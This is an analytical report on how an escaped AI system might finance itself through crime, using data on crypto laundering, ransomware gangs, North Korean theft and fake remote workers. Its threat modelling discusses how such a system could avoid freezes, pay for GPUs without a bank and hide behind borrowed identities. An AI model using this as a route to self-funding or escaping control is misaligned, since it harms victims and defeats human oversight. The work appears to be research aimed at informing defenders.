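A rogue system that earned $1 million a year in cryptocurrency would add about one part in 80,000 to the laundered total, so its payments would be hard to notice by size alone. Investigators would more likely find them by starting from a known crime, a captured server or a supplier that had become suspicious.

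### Freezes and seizures

Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. They made up 84% of illicit volume in Chainalysis' 2025 data. Criminals like their stability and how easy they are to exchange. But unlike bitcoin, stablecoins are issued by companies that can often block an address, which makes the coins there useless to their owner. Some issuers can also destroy coins.

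The US Treasury says stablecoin issuers have helped law enforcement seize hundreds of millions of dollars. In June 2025, American prosecutors sought to confiscate about $225 million in stablecoins that they linked to investment scams. Tether, which issues the most widely used stablecoin, said in early 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion. Those freezes took place over several years, but they equal about 3% of the $129 billion in illicit stablecoin payments that Chainalysis' figures imply for 2025 alone. An issuer has to learn about an address before the owner moves the money, so freezing works best against operators who keep large balances in one place.

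A rogue system could avoid this danger by holding bitcoin, which has no issuer, but it would then be exposed to large price swings. A 30% fall in the month before rent was due would cost it more than any of the laundering fees above.

Governments can also seize bitcoin. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running scam compounds that used forced labour. They also asked a court to confiscate 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, that the government already held. The same day, the US Treasury sanctioned 146 people and companies connected to the group. Prince Group denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

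The bitcoin at stake was worth almost five times the $3.1 billion that Pietschmann and Walker used as their annual world total, so a single case can make recovery rates jump. The coins had been in private wallets, where no exchange or issuer could freeze them, and prosecutors did not explain how the government got control of the keys. Outside researchers connected the coins to a Chinese mining business that had lost a similar amount in 2020, apparently because its software generated keys that were easy to guess. China's computer virus agency accused the United States of that theft.

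Anyone who has the key to a private wallet can spend the money in it. A rogue system has to store its keys somewhere, and if it uses a rented or hijacked server, the server's owner may be able to copy them.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Mixing services pool the deposits of many users, so the ledger no longer shows whose money went where. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, and said users had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. The tracing company Elliptic estimated that about $1.5 billion in criminal proceeds had passed through the mixer, and that $7 billion was closer to its total traffic.

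Unlike earlier mixers, Tornado Cash depended on programs that its creators could no longer change or stop. Six users challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. The law let the Treasury block the property of foreign persons, and the judges held that software that nobody can own or control is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. In August, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the creators, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

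The case exposes a gap in sanctions law that could matter for rogue AI. The law is written for money owned by a person, company or government, and an escaped AI system is none of these. The ruling would not directly protect the AI's coins, because they are still property, but officials might struggle to say which foreign person owned them. They could avoid the problem by treating the coins as stolen or as the proceeds of crime, which a court can confiscate without identifying the thief. Stablecoin issuers could also block the AI's addresses under their own terms.

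### Paying without a bank account

A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet in a fraction of a second without giving a name. The blockchain accepts any payment with a valid signature, whether a human or a machine produced it. An AI system, which can pass a bank's identity check only by deception, can therefore avoid the first barrier in the financial system.

The US Treasury observes that people often need ordinary money to buy goods and services. With only a cryptocurrency wallet, a rogue system could rent GPUs from sellers who accept cryptocurrency, pay for some online services, and hire people who accept it. It could rarely pay a large chip dealer, a power company or a landlord directly. To pay them, it would need a broker, who charges a substantial fee, or a human associate with a bank account, who could keep the money for themselves.

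The barrier therefore grows with the size of the purchase. A system may never have to convert its cryptocurrency to rent one GPU, but to equip a building it would have to deal with firms that expect a bank transfer.

### New rules for stablecoins and payment agents

The United States adopted its first federal rules for stablecoin issuers, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. An issuer must hold a dollar in safe assets for every dollar of coins, follow anti-money-laundering rules, and have the technical means to freeze or destroy coins when it receives a lawful order. Foreign issuers must also be able to obey such orders if they want American exchanges to offer their coins. The act takes effect by 18 January 2027. The detailed anti-money-laundering rules were still to come in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

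These duties apply to issuers and exchanges, not to everyone who holds a coin, so a rogue system could still receive stablecoins in its own wallet from someone who bought them legally. The act makes it more likely that an issuer can freeze those coins once defenders identify the wallet's address, but it does little to help defenders find that address.

The European Union already requires cryptocurrency companies to pass on information about the sender and recipient of each transfer. From July 2027, it will also ban them from offering anonymous accounts or handling coins designed to hide their users' transactions. Fewer lawful companies will then exchange these coins, so an operator that relies on them will probably pay more to convert its money.

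The most specific requirements so far for AI agents that shop for users come from industry standards. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign a digital mandate stating what the agent may buy, so merchants can check that a real customer approved the purchase. An escaped system has no user to sign for it and would need a stolen or borrowed identity. But the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase promotes another standard, x402, which lets a program pay a website in stablecoins without opening an account. If large cloud providers accepted such payments from unknown wallets, a rogue system could buy much more computing power without a bank.

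## Ransomware as a profitable digital enterprise

Ransomware gangs demand money to restore files they have encrypted, to keep copied files private, or both. They ship nothing, seldom meet their victims, and collect almost all their income in cryptocurrency, so they are probably the closest human equivalent of a rogue AI system that supports itself through crime. One difference is that many gang members live in Russia, which tolerates them.

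### How gangs divide the work and the money

Most large gangs lease their software to other criminals, called affiliates, in an arrangement known as ransomware as a service. The gang's operators write the software, run the website where victims negotiate, and threaten to publish stolen files on a "leak site". Affiliates carry out the attacks and usually do the bargaining. Some affiliates buy access to company networks from access brokers, who have already broken in. Victims often hire professional negotiators.

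Ransomware operators commonly take a fifth of each ransom. LockBit, the biggest gang of 2023, took that share, according to the security company Trend Micro. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) traced 17 payments to the Conti gang that were immediately split between two wallets. The gang's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%. The drug market Silk Road charged its sellers less than half that rate, but it did not have to supply them with software.

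Access to victims' networks is cheap compared with the ransoms victims pay. Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) estimates that access brokers earned about $14 million in 2025, about 1.7% of what victims paid in ransoms. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, although access with full administrative control still costs much more. Comparing brokers' income with total ransoms overstates the return on buying access, because many attacks don't involve a broker and many purchases never lead to a ransom.

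### Inside the Conti gang

Conti was one of the largest ransomware gangs of 2020 and 2021. In February 2022 it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a Ukrainian security researcher leaked its internal chats. Gray and colleagues studied more than 168,000 messages from 463 accounts, covering about 20 months.

The gang had salaried programmers, system administrators and recruiters. A manager called Mango sent Conti's leader the following monthly budget for one part of the organisation:

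| Team | People | Monthly pay | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Taking apart other people's software | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Gathering public information | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Labour was by far the largest expense. Of the $31.2 million in spending that Gray and colleagues traced, at least $21.9 million went on salaries and only $3.8 million clearly went on reimbursing members for purchases. Most of the work was mundane. The most active people in the chats were managers, who approved expenses, handed out tasks and reminded staff to send their wallet addresses.

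Hiding made it harder for Conti to manage people. Recruiters advertised on ordinary Russian job sites and gave applicants vague or false descriptions of the work. Some employees didn't know the name of their employer and asked why it paid them in cryptocurrency. This let Conti hire people who might have refused to join a gang, but its managers then had to keep deceiving them. Members also carelessly sent $4.3 million to Gemini, an American cryptocurrency exchange that checks its customers' identities. In August 2021, an unhappy affiliate published the gang's training materials.

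Conti's profit is less clear. Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in income, two and a half times its expenses, but that figure includes the affiliates' share. If the gang kept only 20%, it received $15.6 million, half of what it spent. Gray and colleagues must therefore have missed a lot of income, or the gang kept more than 20% when its own employees carried out the attack. Chainalysis found $180 million in payments to Conti in 2021 alone. If the gang kept a fifth of that, it received $36 million. Its traced expenses were about $19 million a year, so it would have made a profit of about $17 million.

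Conti closed within three months of the leak, and the United States offered $10 million for information on its leaders. Researchers widely regard the gangs Black Basta and Royal as its successors, and Royal later renamed itself BlackSuit. Under those three names, the successors took in about $281 million between 2022 and 2024, according to FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025). The skills and contacts of Conti's members remained very valuable even though the organisation was fragile.

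### How much victims pay in total

Chainalysis measures ransoms by identifying wallets that belong to gangs and adding up what those wallets receive. FinCEN instead adds up the payments that financial institutions report to it.

| Year | Chainalysis | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | |
| 2022 | $567 million | about $620 million |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million |
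| 2025 | $820 million so far | |

The Chainalysis figures for 2021 and 2022 come from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story*. FinCEN's figure for 2022 is calculated from the 77% rise it reported for 2023. TRM Labs estimated about $850 million for 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

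Chainalysis tends to revise its ransom totals upward after publication, as it does its totals for other crime. It first estimated payments at $1.1 billion for 2023 and $813 million for 2024. It expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million, so the apparent 8% fall from 2024 to 2025 may disappear.

Public records listed $17.1 million in ransoms paid to Conti and its predecessor, Ryuk. Gray and colleagues found another $83.9 million by searching for payments that came almost entirely from reputable exchanges, were split in exact multiples of 5%, and led to a wallet mentioned in the gang's chats. The method could include a few payments that were not ransoms, and it misses any ransom that the gang didn't split.

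FinCEN's totals are close to Chainalysis' worldwide totals even though they cover only what institutions report to the American government. But FinCEN's data include attempted payments, and several institutions can report the same payment. This overcounting may be making up for victims that FinCEN never hears about, so the match is limited evidence that the totals are accurate.

### How many victims pay

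Chainalysis reports a steep fall in the share of ransomware victims who pay. The share fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and then to about 28% in 2025. But gangs also claimed 50% more attacks that year, and some of those claims were false, which makes the share who pay look smaller. The incident response company Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had relisted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites.

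Companies that help victims also see few payments. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that just over 20% of the cases the company handled in the third quarter of 2026 ended in payment. Surveys give much higher figures. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of organisations whose files had been encrypted paid, close to the average of the past four years. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint found that 54% of victims worldwide pay.

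Part of the gap arises because Sophos' figure leaves out victims whose files were copied but not encrypted, and those victims have less reason to pay. A company that cannot operate without its encrypted files may have to pay to get them back. If the files were only copied, paying gets the company just the gang's promise to delete the copies, which it cannot verify. The overall decline may therefore partly reflect a shift towards theft without encryption, rather than a greater willingness to refuse.

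The experience of the gang Clop fits this explanation. In 2021, Clop bought an exploit for a flaw in a widely used file-transfer product, reportedly for a few hundred thousand dollars, and stole data from more than 100 organisations. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to a quarter of the victims paid, earning the gang tens of millions of dollars. Clop had run four more such campaigns by the end of 2025, but the method has become less profitable.

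Typical payments are even harder to estimate. For 2024, FinCEN's median was $155,257 and Chainalysis' was $12,738. Chainalysis can see small payments that no bank reports, which probably explains much of the difference. Chainalysis' median rose to $59,556 in 2025. Among Coveware's clients, who can afford professional help, the median rose from $150,000 to $400,000 between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the average fell from $1.9 million to $1.0 million. A few very large payments by law firms had raised the second-quarter average. An operator with such irregular income needs savings to pay its rent in a bad quarter, and it could lose those savings to thieves or the police.

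### What happened to LockBit and ALPHV

The ransomware trade lost its two highest-earning gangs within a few weeks in early 2024. FinCEN attributes $395 million in payments between 2022 and 2024 to ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, and $252 million to LockBit.

In February 2024, British, American and other police forces took over LockBit's websites and found that the gang had kept the data of victims who had paid to have it deleted. LockBit was back online at a new address within days, but its income fell by 79% in the second half of the year, according to Chainalysis data reported in TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024*. Britain's National Crime Agency counted 194 affiliates before the operation and only 69 still active in May.

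LockBit then had trouble finding new affiliates. In May 2025, someone hacked the gang and published a database covering the previous December to April. It contained more than 3,600 invitations to become an affiliate for a fee of about $700 to $810. Only 12 of the applicants whose invitations used bitcoin paid, according to the security company Gen Digital. Others may have paid in Monero, which is much harder to trace, so the total is unknown.

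The FBI disrupted the ransomware gang ALPHV in December 2023, but the gang's own operators destroyed the business. In February 2024, an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system, and Change Healthcare's parent company paid a ransom of $22 million. The affiliate then complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV had kept all of it. The operators put up a fake police notice and disappeared. The affiliate claimed to still have the stolen data, and a newer gang, RansomHub, used it to demand a second ransom.

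As with the exit scams on darknet markets, the theft made sense if the operators expected to close soon. Their normal share of 10% to 20% would have been $2.2 million to $4.4 million, so cheating gained them at least $17.6 million more. They would have needed roughly $88 million in further ransoms to earn that much from a 20% share, and police pressure had made it less likely that they would last long enough. Defenders can therefore cause betrayals just by convincing partners that a business has no future.

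### How fast the trade recovered

Ransom payments fell by 35% in 2024 by Chainalysis' first count, or 29% by its revised one. Nearly all of the drop came in the second half of the year, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments drop for first time in years following law enforcement disruptions*. Jackie Burns Koven of Chainalysis gave much of the credit to the police and said the two collapses had made affiliates and victims distrustful, but she also said victims had become better prepared. Payments had fallen by 42% in 2022 and then more than doubled in 2023, so a large drop in a single year is weak evidence for any one cause.

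FinCEN counted only 2% fewer ransomware incidents in 2024 than in 2023, although the money paid fell by a third. The number of new victims claimed by gangs then rose by half in 2025. Gangs claimed 4,641 victims in the first half of 2026, up from 4,381 a year earlier, according to Bitdefender figures in inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports new highs in the third quarter.

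Attackers were therefore easy to replace, but large gangs were not. In Gizmodo's *A Lot of People Just Refused to Make Ransomware Payments in 2024*, Lizzie Cookson of Coveware said that no group had quickly taken over the two gangs' share of the market, although groups had done so after earlier collapses. By the third quarter of 2026, no gang accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases, and attackers working alone had as large a share as the leading gang. The market looks less fragmented in Arete (2026), where two gangs, Akira and Qilin, made up almost a third of the incidents recorded in the first quarter.

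Victims are more likely to pay a ransomware gang that is known for restoring files. But being well known also attracts the police, and a gang that changes its name to avoid them has to rebuild its reputation, like a darknet seller with a new identity. A rogue AI system that relied on extortion would face the same tradeoff, though it could avoid this by stealing money directly.

### What AI has changed

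AI can replace much of the labour that Conti paid for. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The agent helped break into networks, read stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could afford, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The case shows that one person with an AI agent can do a team's work, but not how much money this brings in, because Anthropic did not say how many victims paid.

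The same report described a person in Britain who apparently could not have written ransomware without Claude's help and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. In mid-2025, researchers found that a ransomware gang called Global Group offered its affiliates an AI chat system for negotiating with victims, which would help affiliates who spoke little English.

The ransomware that the security company ESET announced in August 2025 as the first powered by AI was a prototype built by researchers at New York University. According to SC Media, Proofpoint found in July 2026 that criminals were using AI mostly to write convincing messages and research their targets, and less in the ransomware itself.

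AI tools and automation have also helped lower the price of access, along with a glut of stolen passwords, according to Darkweb IQ, which tracks these prices. Yet total payments stayed flat in 2025 while claimed attacks rose by half. Cheaper attacks don't make victims more willing to pay, and more attackers now compete for the ones who will. Newer agents could still raise payments by finding more valuable victims or doing more damage.

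Cheap labour would help a rogue AI system more than it helps a human gang. If 300 copies of a very large model shared the same machines, running each copy day and night would cost about $950 to $1,570 a month at the rental prices estimated earlier, compared with an average of $1,806 for each member of Mango's teams. A rogue system would also not have to deceive its copies about their employer, and no copy would take wages to an exchange that checks identities.

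### Why no gang has become a large company

Ransomware gangs together earn far less than large, lawful technology companies. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, had revenue of $9.2 billion in the year to July 2025, about 11 times what all ransomware gangs received in 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year. Ransomware causes losses far larger than the ransoms it brings in. Chainalysis cites an estimate that one 2025 attack, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, cost about $2.5 billion, or three times the ransoms paid worldwide that year.

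Individual gangs are much smaller still. A gang with 6% of the ransomware trade would collect about $49 million a year. At the usual rate, its operators would keep about $10 million, and the rest would go to the affiliates who carry out the attacks. The operators' share would be enough to rent two or three of the 20-machine clusters that a model with 10 trillion weights might need. A rogue AI system that carried out its own attacks could keep the affiliates' share too and rent between 9 and 14 clusters, enough to run several thousand copies of itself.

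A rogue AI funded by ransomware could not afford to develop a leading model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even ALPHV and its affiliates took in only $395 million in the years FinCEN studied. All ransomware income in 2025 would have paid for a few such models at most, and the two gangs that earned the most did not hold that position for long.

Human gangs may also stay small because their members want to spend the money. Conti's wages and its affiliates' shares went to people who had living expenses and, in some cases, planned to retire. A rogue AI system could spend nearly all of its income on more computing power, so it might grow faster from the same revenue than any gang has tried to. It would still depend on victims who are increasingly reluctant to pay, and the police would have more reason to look for it as its income rose.

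## North Korea's income under sanctions

UN sanctions close most of the lawful world economy to the entire North Korean state. This makes North Korea a better test of whether exclusion cripples an actor than ransomware gangs, whose members can usually still open bank accounts and buy what they need in ordinary shops. North Korea probably earned more foreign currency in 2024 than before the strictest sanctions began, and the FBI blames it for what may be the largest theft in history.

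### What the sanctions did to trade

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after a nuclear test, and made them much stricter in 2016 and 2017. The country may not trade in weapons or export coal, iron, seafood or textiles, and it may import only 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year. Other countries must freeze the assets of the state bodies behind its weapons programmes. They also had until December 2019 to send home all North Koreans earning money on their territory.

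South Korea's trade agency, KOTRA, put the North's exports at $2.8 billion in 2016 and $0.24 billion in 2018, a fall of 91%. By 2024, they had recovered only to about $0.36 billion. These figures come mostly from other countries' customs records, which leave out smuggling. The economy as a whole suffered less, because most of it doesn't depend on trade. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018.

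Enforcement has since weakened. Newsday reported that Russia had vetoed a resolution on the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions. In October 2024, eleven countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) describes a human rights group's finding that banned coal exports, which use forced labour and ships that pass through China and Russia, have recovered. Some countries still act on violations. Cambodia seized three ships with North Korean cargo, according to an American government memorandum reported in Kim's *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says* (2026).

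The best account of North Korea's online income is MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) ranks it among the most comprehensive overviews of the subject. But much of the MSMT report's evidence is unpublished information from governments hostile to North Korea, so outsiders can check the cryptocurrency payments more easily than the estimates of total income.

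MSMT estimates that cryptocurrency theft brought in at least $1.19 billion in 2024, about a third of North Korea's foreign currency income. That implies total foreign currency income of roughly $3.6 billion, more than all the country's exports in 2016. Weapons sales to Russia, worth billions, were another large part of it. Theft and the remote workers described below together brought in $1.5 billion to $2 billion, equal to 55% to 70% of 2016 exports. Cybercrime alone therefore replaced much of the lost trade, but probably not all of it.

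North Korea is still extremely poor compared with South Korea. The South has only about twice as many people, but it exported goods worth some $680 billion in 2024, almost 200 times the North's total foreign income. Sanctions explain only part of that gap, since the North was already poor before them. The comparison suggests that an excluded actor can fund a few priorities, such as missiles, while falling far behind lawful competitors overall.

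### Stealing cryptocurrency

North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and turned to cryptocurrency around 2017, when exchanges were growing quickly and had weak security. Their recent thefts are much larger:

| Year | Cryptocurrency stolen |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about $0.8 billion |
| 2024 | at least $1.19 billion |
| 2025 | more than $2 billion |
| 2026 | $6.3 billion from Binance alone |

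The 2023 figure follows from MSMT's statement that thefts rose by about half in 2024. The 2025 figure is a US government estimate reported in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). For comparison, ransomware gangs worldwide received about $820 million in 2025.

This income is very uneven. The three largest of the 31 thefts that MSMT lists for 2024 account for 70% of the money. TraderTraitor, a hacking group in North Korea's military intelligence service, took $2.58 billion of the $2.84 billion stolen between January 2024 and September 2025.

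TraderTraitor's largest theft in that period was $1.46 billion from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit in February 2025. The hackers broke into Safe{Wallet}, which supplied Bybit's software for approving payments, rather than Bybit itself. They sent a Safe{Wallet} developer malicious code, probably disguised as a job test. The developer's computer gave them access to Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account, where they altered the screen that Bybit's staff used. The staff then handed over control of the wallet while thinking they were approving a routine transfer.

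### The Binance theft

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost $6.3 billion to hackers on 29 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, summarises the company's account of how the hackers prepared. In June, a developer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, had a video interview with the head of a fictitious company and downloaded malicious code afterwards.

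On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. They waited nine days before stealing anything. The first withdrawals removed 233 million coins of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, and the last came almost four hours later.

It is hard to tell how much the AI tool mattered. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists the tool, the fake interview and the tampered software as means of attack. According to Binance, the tool helped the hackers spread within the company after they had already gained access. The theft is therefore weak evidence that AI has made hackers more capable, though it suggests that a company's own agents can be useful to an intruder.

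*FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor within days. North Korea denies the accusation. The methods closely match earlier thefts, but other hackers could copy them, so the attribution depends largely on evidence that the FBI holds.

Binance also said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. North Korea can keep attacking after that many failures because it rarely loses more than some accounts and malware when an attack fails. A rogue AI system might reveal its location with each failed attack.

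### From stolen coins to spendable money

Stolen cryptocurrency is of limited use for buying missile parts, so North Korea converts it into ordinary currency. According to MSMT, the hackers usually exchange it for bitcoin, sometimes pass it through mixing services and store it in private wallets. Later they convert it into Tether's stablecoin and send it to brokers, mostly in China. The brokers keep a share and pay the rest in Chinese yuan into accounts that North Koreans control under other people's names.

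Stolen cryptocurrency can be harder to launder than to steal. In March 2024, a developer who was probably North Korean stole $62.5 million in the cryptocurrency ether from Munchables, an online game that employed him. The services that could quickly move the coins to another blockchain accepted at most 3 ether at a time, so moving all 17,414 would have taken more than 5,800 transfers. The official route had no limit but took 14 days. The thief cashed out only $6,220 and returned the rest the next day.

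MSMT gives no figure for how much North Korea loses between stealing money and being able to spend it, but other evidence allows a rough estimate. Bybit's chief executive said in April 2025 that 3.84% of the money stolen from the exchange had been frozen. After an earlier theft of over $600 million from the game Axie Infinity, investigators recovered about 10%, adjusted for a fall in prices. Launderers charge roughly 5% to 20%, though some Chinese networks offer subsidised rates.

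| | Frozen or recovered | Brokers' fees | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| High estimate | 10% | 20% | 28% |

On these assumptions, the Bybit theft left North Korea with between $1.05 billion and $1.33 billion. North Korea's losses can be much higher. In 2022, Reuters cited an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that North Korea sometimes gets only a third of what it steals. Binance says its response to the October theft froze about $2.85 billion. If all of that came from the stolen $6.3 billion, the thieves lost 45% before paying any broker.

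Cashing out stolen cryptocurrency also takes time, and its price can collapse in the meantime. According to MSMT, North Korea had probably cashed out all the Bybit money by September 2025, about seven months after the theft. At that pace, cashing out the $3.45 billion that Binance may have failed to freeze would take almost a year and a half. Chainalysis was tracking unlaundered coins from 49 older North Korean thefts, and their value fell from $170 million to $65 million in the first half of 2022.

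For a rogue AI system trying to grow, the delay acts like another fee. If the money arrives evenly over seven months, the average wait is three and a half months. The hidden operator with criminal income in the earlier example grew by 5.5% a month, so money that arrives three and a half months late is worth about 17% less to it.

The stolen money usually moves fastest at the start. After the Binance theft, the hackers made thousands of apparently automated transactions within days, Greig reports. The FBI asked cryptocurrency companies to block a list of the hackers' addresses, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Software can carry out the early steps in seconds, but cashing out depends on a limited number of brokers. One broker for the Bybit money, in Hong Kong, had handled more than $100 million by April 2025. Another, in Russia, cashed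 out at least $60 million, only some of it from Bybit.

North Korea can avoid brokers when a supplier accepts cryptocurrency. MSMT found that a North Korean agent intended to buy an armoured vehicle for nearly $1 million in Tether's stablecoin. It also found that arms dealers had a contract to sell anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in the same currency. A rogue system that rented GPUs with cryptocurrency would also avoid brokers.

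### Remote workers under false identities

North Korea also earns money by getting its citizens hired as remote programmers and designers under false names. MSMT estimates that this brought in $350 million to $800 million in 2024. It counted 1,000 to 2,000 such workers abroad in early 2025, mostly in China, and 450 to 1,200 in North Korea. A UN panel had estimated 3,000 to 10,000 abroad in 2023.

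These estimates are hard to reconcile. Workers posted abroad earn about $10,000 a month on average, and those at home may earn about as much. At that rate, MSMT's 1,450 to 3,200 workers would bring in only $174 million to $384 million a year. The team calls its count conservative, so there may be many more workers, or the estimate of total income may be too high. An American criminal case gives the average wage some independent support. In December 2024, prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme in which at least 130 workers earned at least $88 million in about six years, or about $9,400 a month each.

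A worker first gets an identity, which may be stolen, forged or rented from a real person. Workers also use AI image generators to make faces that an image search won't match to anyone else. The worker then applies for jobs, often through freelance websites, and may list other invented people as references. One worker used at least 12 identities in Europe and the United States.

If an employer expects to send a laptop to an address in its own country, someone there has to receive it, keep it on and let the worker control it from abroad. Christina Chapman did this at her home in Arizona, helping North Koreans get jobs at 309 American companies and bring in more than $17 million. Police found more than 90 laptops in her home, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

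The workers also need helpers to get paid. According to MSMT, a woman in Argentina maintained more than 20 accounts with the payment company Payoneer for two of the workers, using other people's identities, mostly those of Argentines. Payment companies often block such accounts, which is one reason the workers increasingly ask for cryptocurrency. Some workers have set up American companies to receive their wages.

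Carelessness has often exposed the workers to investigators. Analysts at 38 North found a misconfigured storage server that revealed North Korean animators working on foreign productions, and someone left false CVs and interview scripts on a public website. A worker can also lose a job for poor work without being identified. One programmer in Laos lost a contract for missing deadlines and found work with a similar American company the following year. His team freelanced for another American company for eight years.

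AI has made the deception easier. The workers use chatbots to write applications and prepare for interviews. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that some could not write basic code or professional English without its Claude models, yet had passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. Some employers may therefore have unknowingly hired what is in effect an AI system with a human operator.

### What a rogue AI system would lack

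North Korea has advantages that a rogue AI system would not have by default. Its hackers can work from inside the country, where foreign police cannot arrest them and the army deters raids. If defenders close an account or seize a server, the hackers are therefore free to start again. A rogue system may be running on the seized server, in which case the seizure could shut it down.

North Korea also has powerful neighbours that tolerate its activities. MSMT members gave China the names and bank details of several people who launder money for North Korea, and China did not indicate that it had acted on them. Brokers who expect such protection should charge North Korea less than they would charge a client that every government wanted to shut down. North Korea's sanctions evasion extends beyond its neighbours. Before publishing *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*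 (2026), MSMT notified 35 countries about North Korean labourers on their territory.

North Korea gets very cheap labour because it controls its people. MSMT reports that remote workers may keep as little as 5% to 10% of what they earn, and that security officers watch some teams to prevent defections. Many workers also have relatives in North Korea whom the state can punish if the workers flee. A rogue AI system could not control its human helpers through their families in the same way, so it would have to pay them enough to keep them loyal.

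North Korea also has the advantage of having spent almost a decade building its network of cryptocurrency brokers. A newly escaped system would be closer to the thief at Munchables, able to steal a fortune but not to spend it. If the system found a way to spend what it stole, theft could pay for far more than ransomware could. Even by the low estimate, what North Korea kept from Bybit would cover several training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars each, if someone would sell the system that much computing power.

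The remote workers are a closer model because their basic method needs no territory or army. An AI system could do the work itself, at any hour and in any language. If 300 copies of a very large model each earned $10,000 a month, they would bring in $3 million a month, six to ten times the rent estimated earlier for the machines they shared. But they would need hundreds of credible identities, along with people to receive laptops and wages, and each of these people could cheat the AI or expose it.

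Those earnings may not last. If a rogue system can do a programmer's job, lawful AI systems can probably do it too, and employers will have less reason to pay a stranger $10,000 a month. The rogue system could then charge less, but a legal provider would have cheaper computing power and no need to hide.

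## Safe havens and the price of protection

A safe haven is a territory whose rulers tolerate or protect an illicit operator. North Korea is an extreme case, because its hackers work for the state that shelters them. Most criminals have to reach an agreement with a government whose interests are different from their own.

A government may leave criminals alone because it cannot stop them, because it chooses not to, or because it benefits from their work and actively helps them. If it is too weak to act, the criminals have no protector and are safe only until someone stronger arrives. Weak governments still attract criminals. Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals* describes Asian crime syndicates spreading into remote and poorly prepared areas in 2025, partly as a hedge against future crackdowns.

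Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a government cannot stop crime or chooses to tolerate it, because a government that tolerates crime has good reason to say it cannot stop it. In December 2024, Cambodia's interior minister said that human traffickers had become too sophisticated for the state to handle. Humanity Research Consultancy's *Policies and Patterns* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 50 experts, officials' foreign counterparts and survivors, concluded that the main obstacle was political. Training and equipment can help a weak police force, but a complicit one may use them to protect the criminals.

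### How a haven lowers several costs at once

The hidden operator with criminal income in the earlier growth example pays 1.5 times the legal price, loses 2% of its machines a month and grows by 5.5% a month. In a haven, police would seize fewer machines, which would lower its loss rate. Suppliers would face less danger and charge a smaller illicit premium. The operator could also run its machines openly instead of leaving some idle, so each would earn more. The table below uses invented values for these changes.

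| Change | Monthly growth |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Loss rate falls from 2% to 0.5% | 7.0% |
| Income per unit rises from 15 to 18 | 9.0% |
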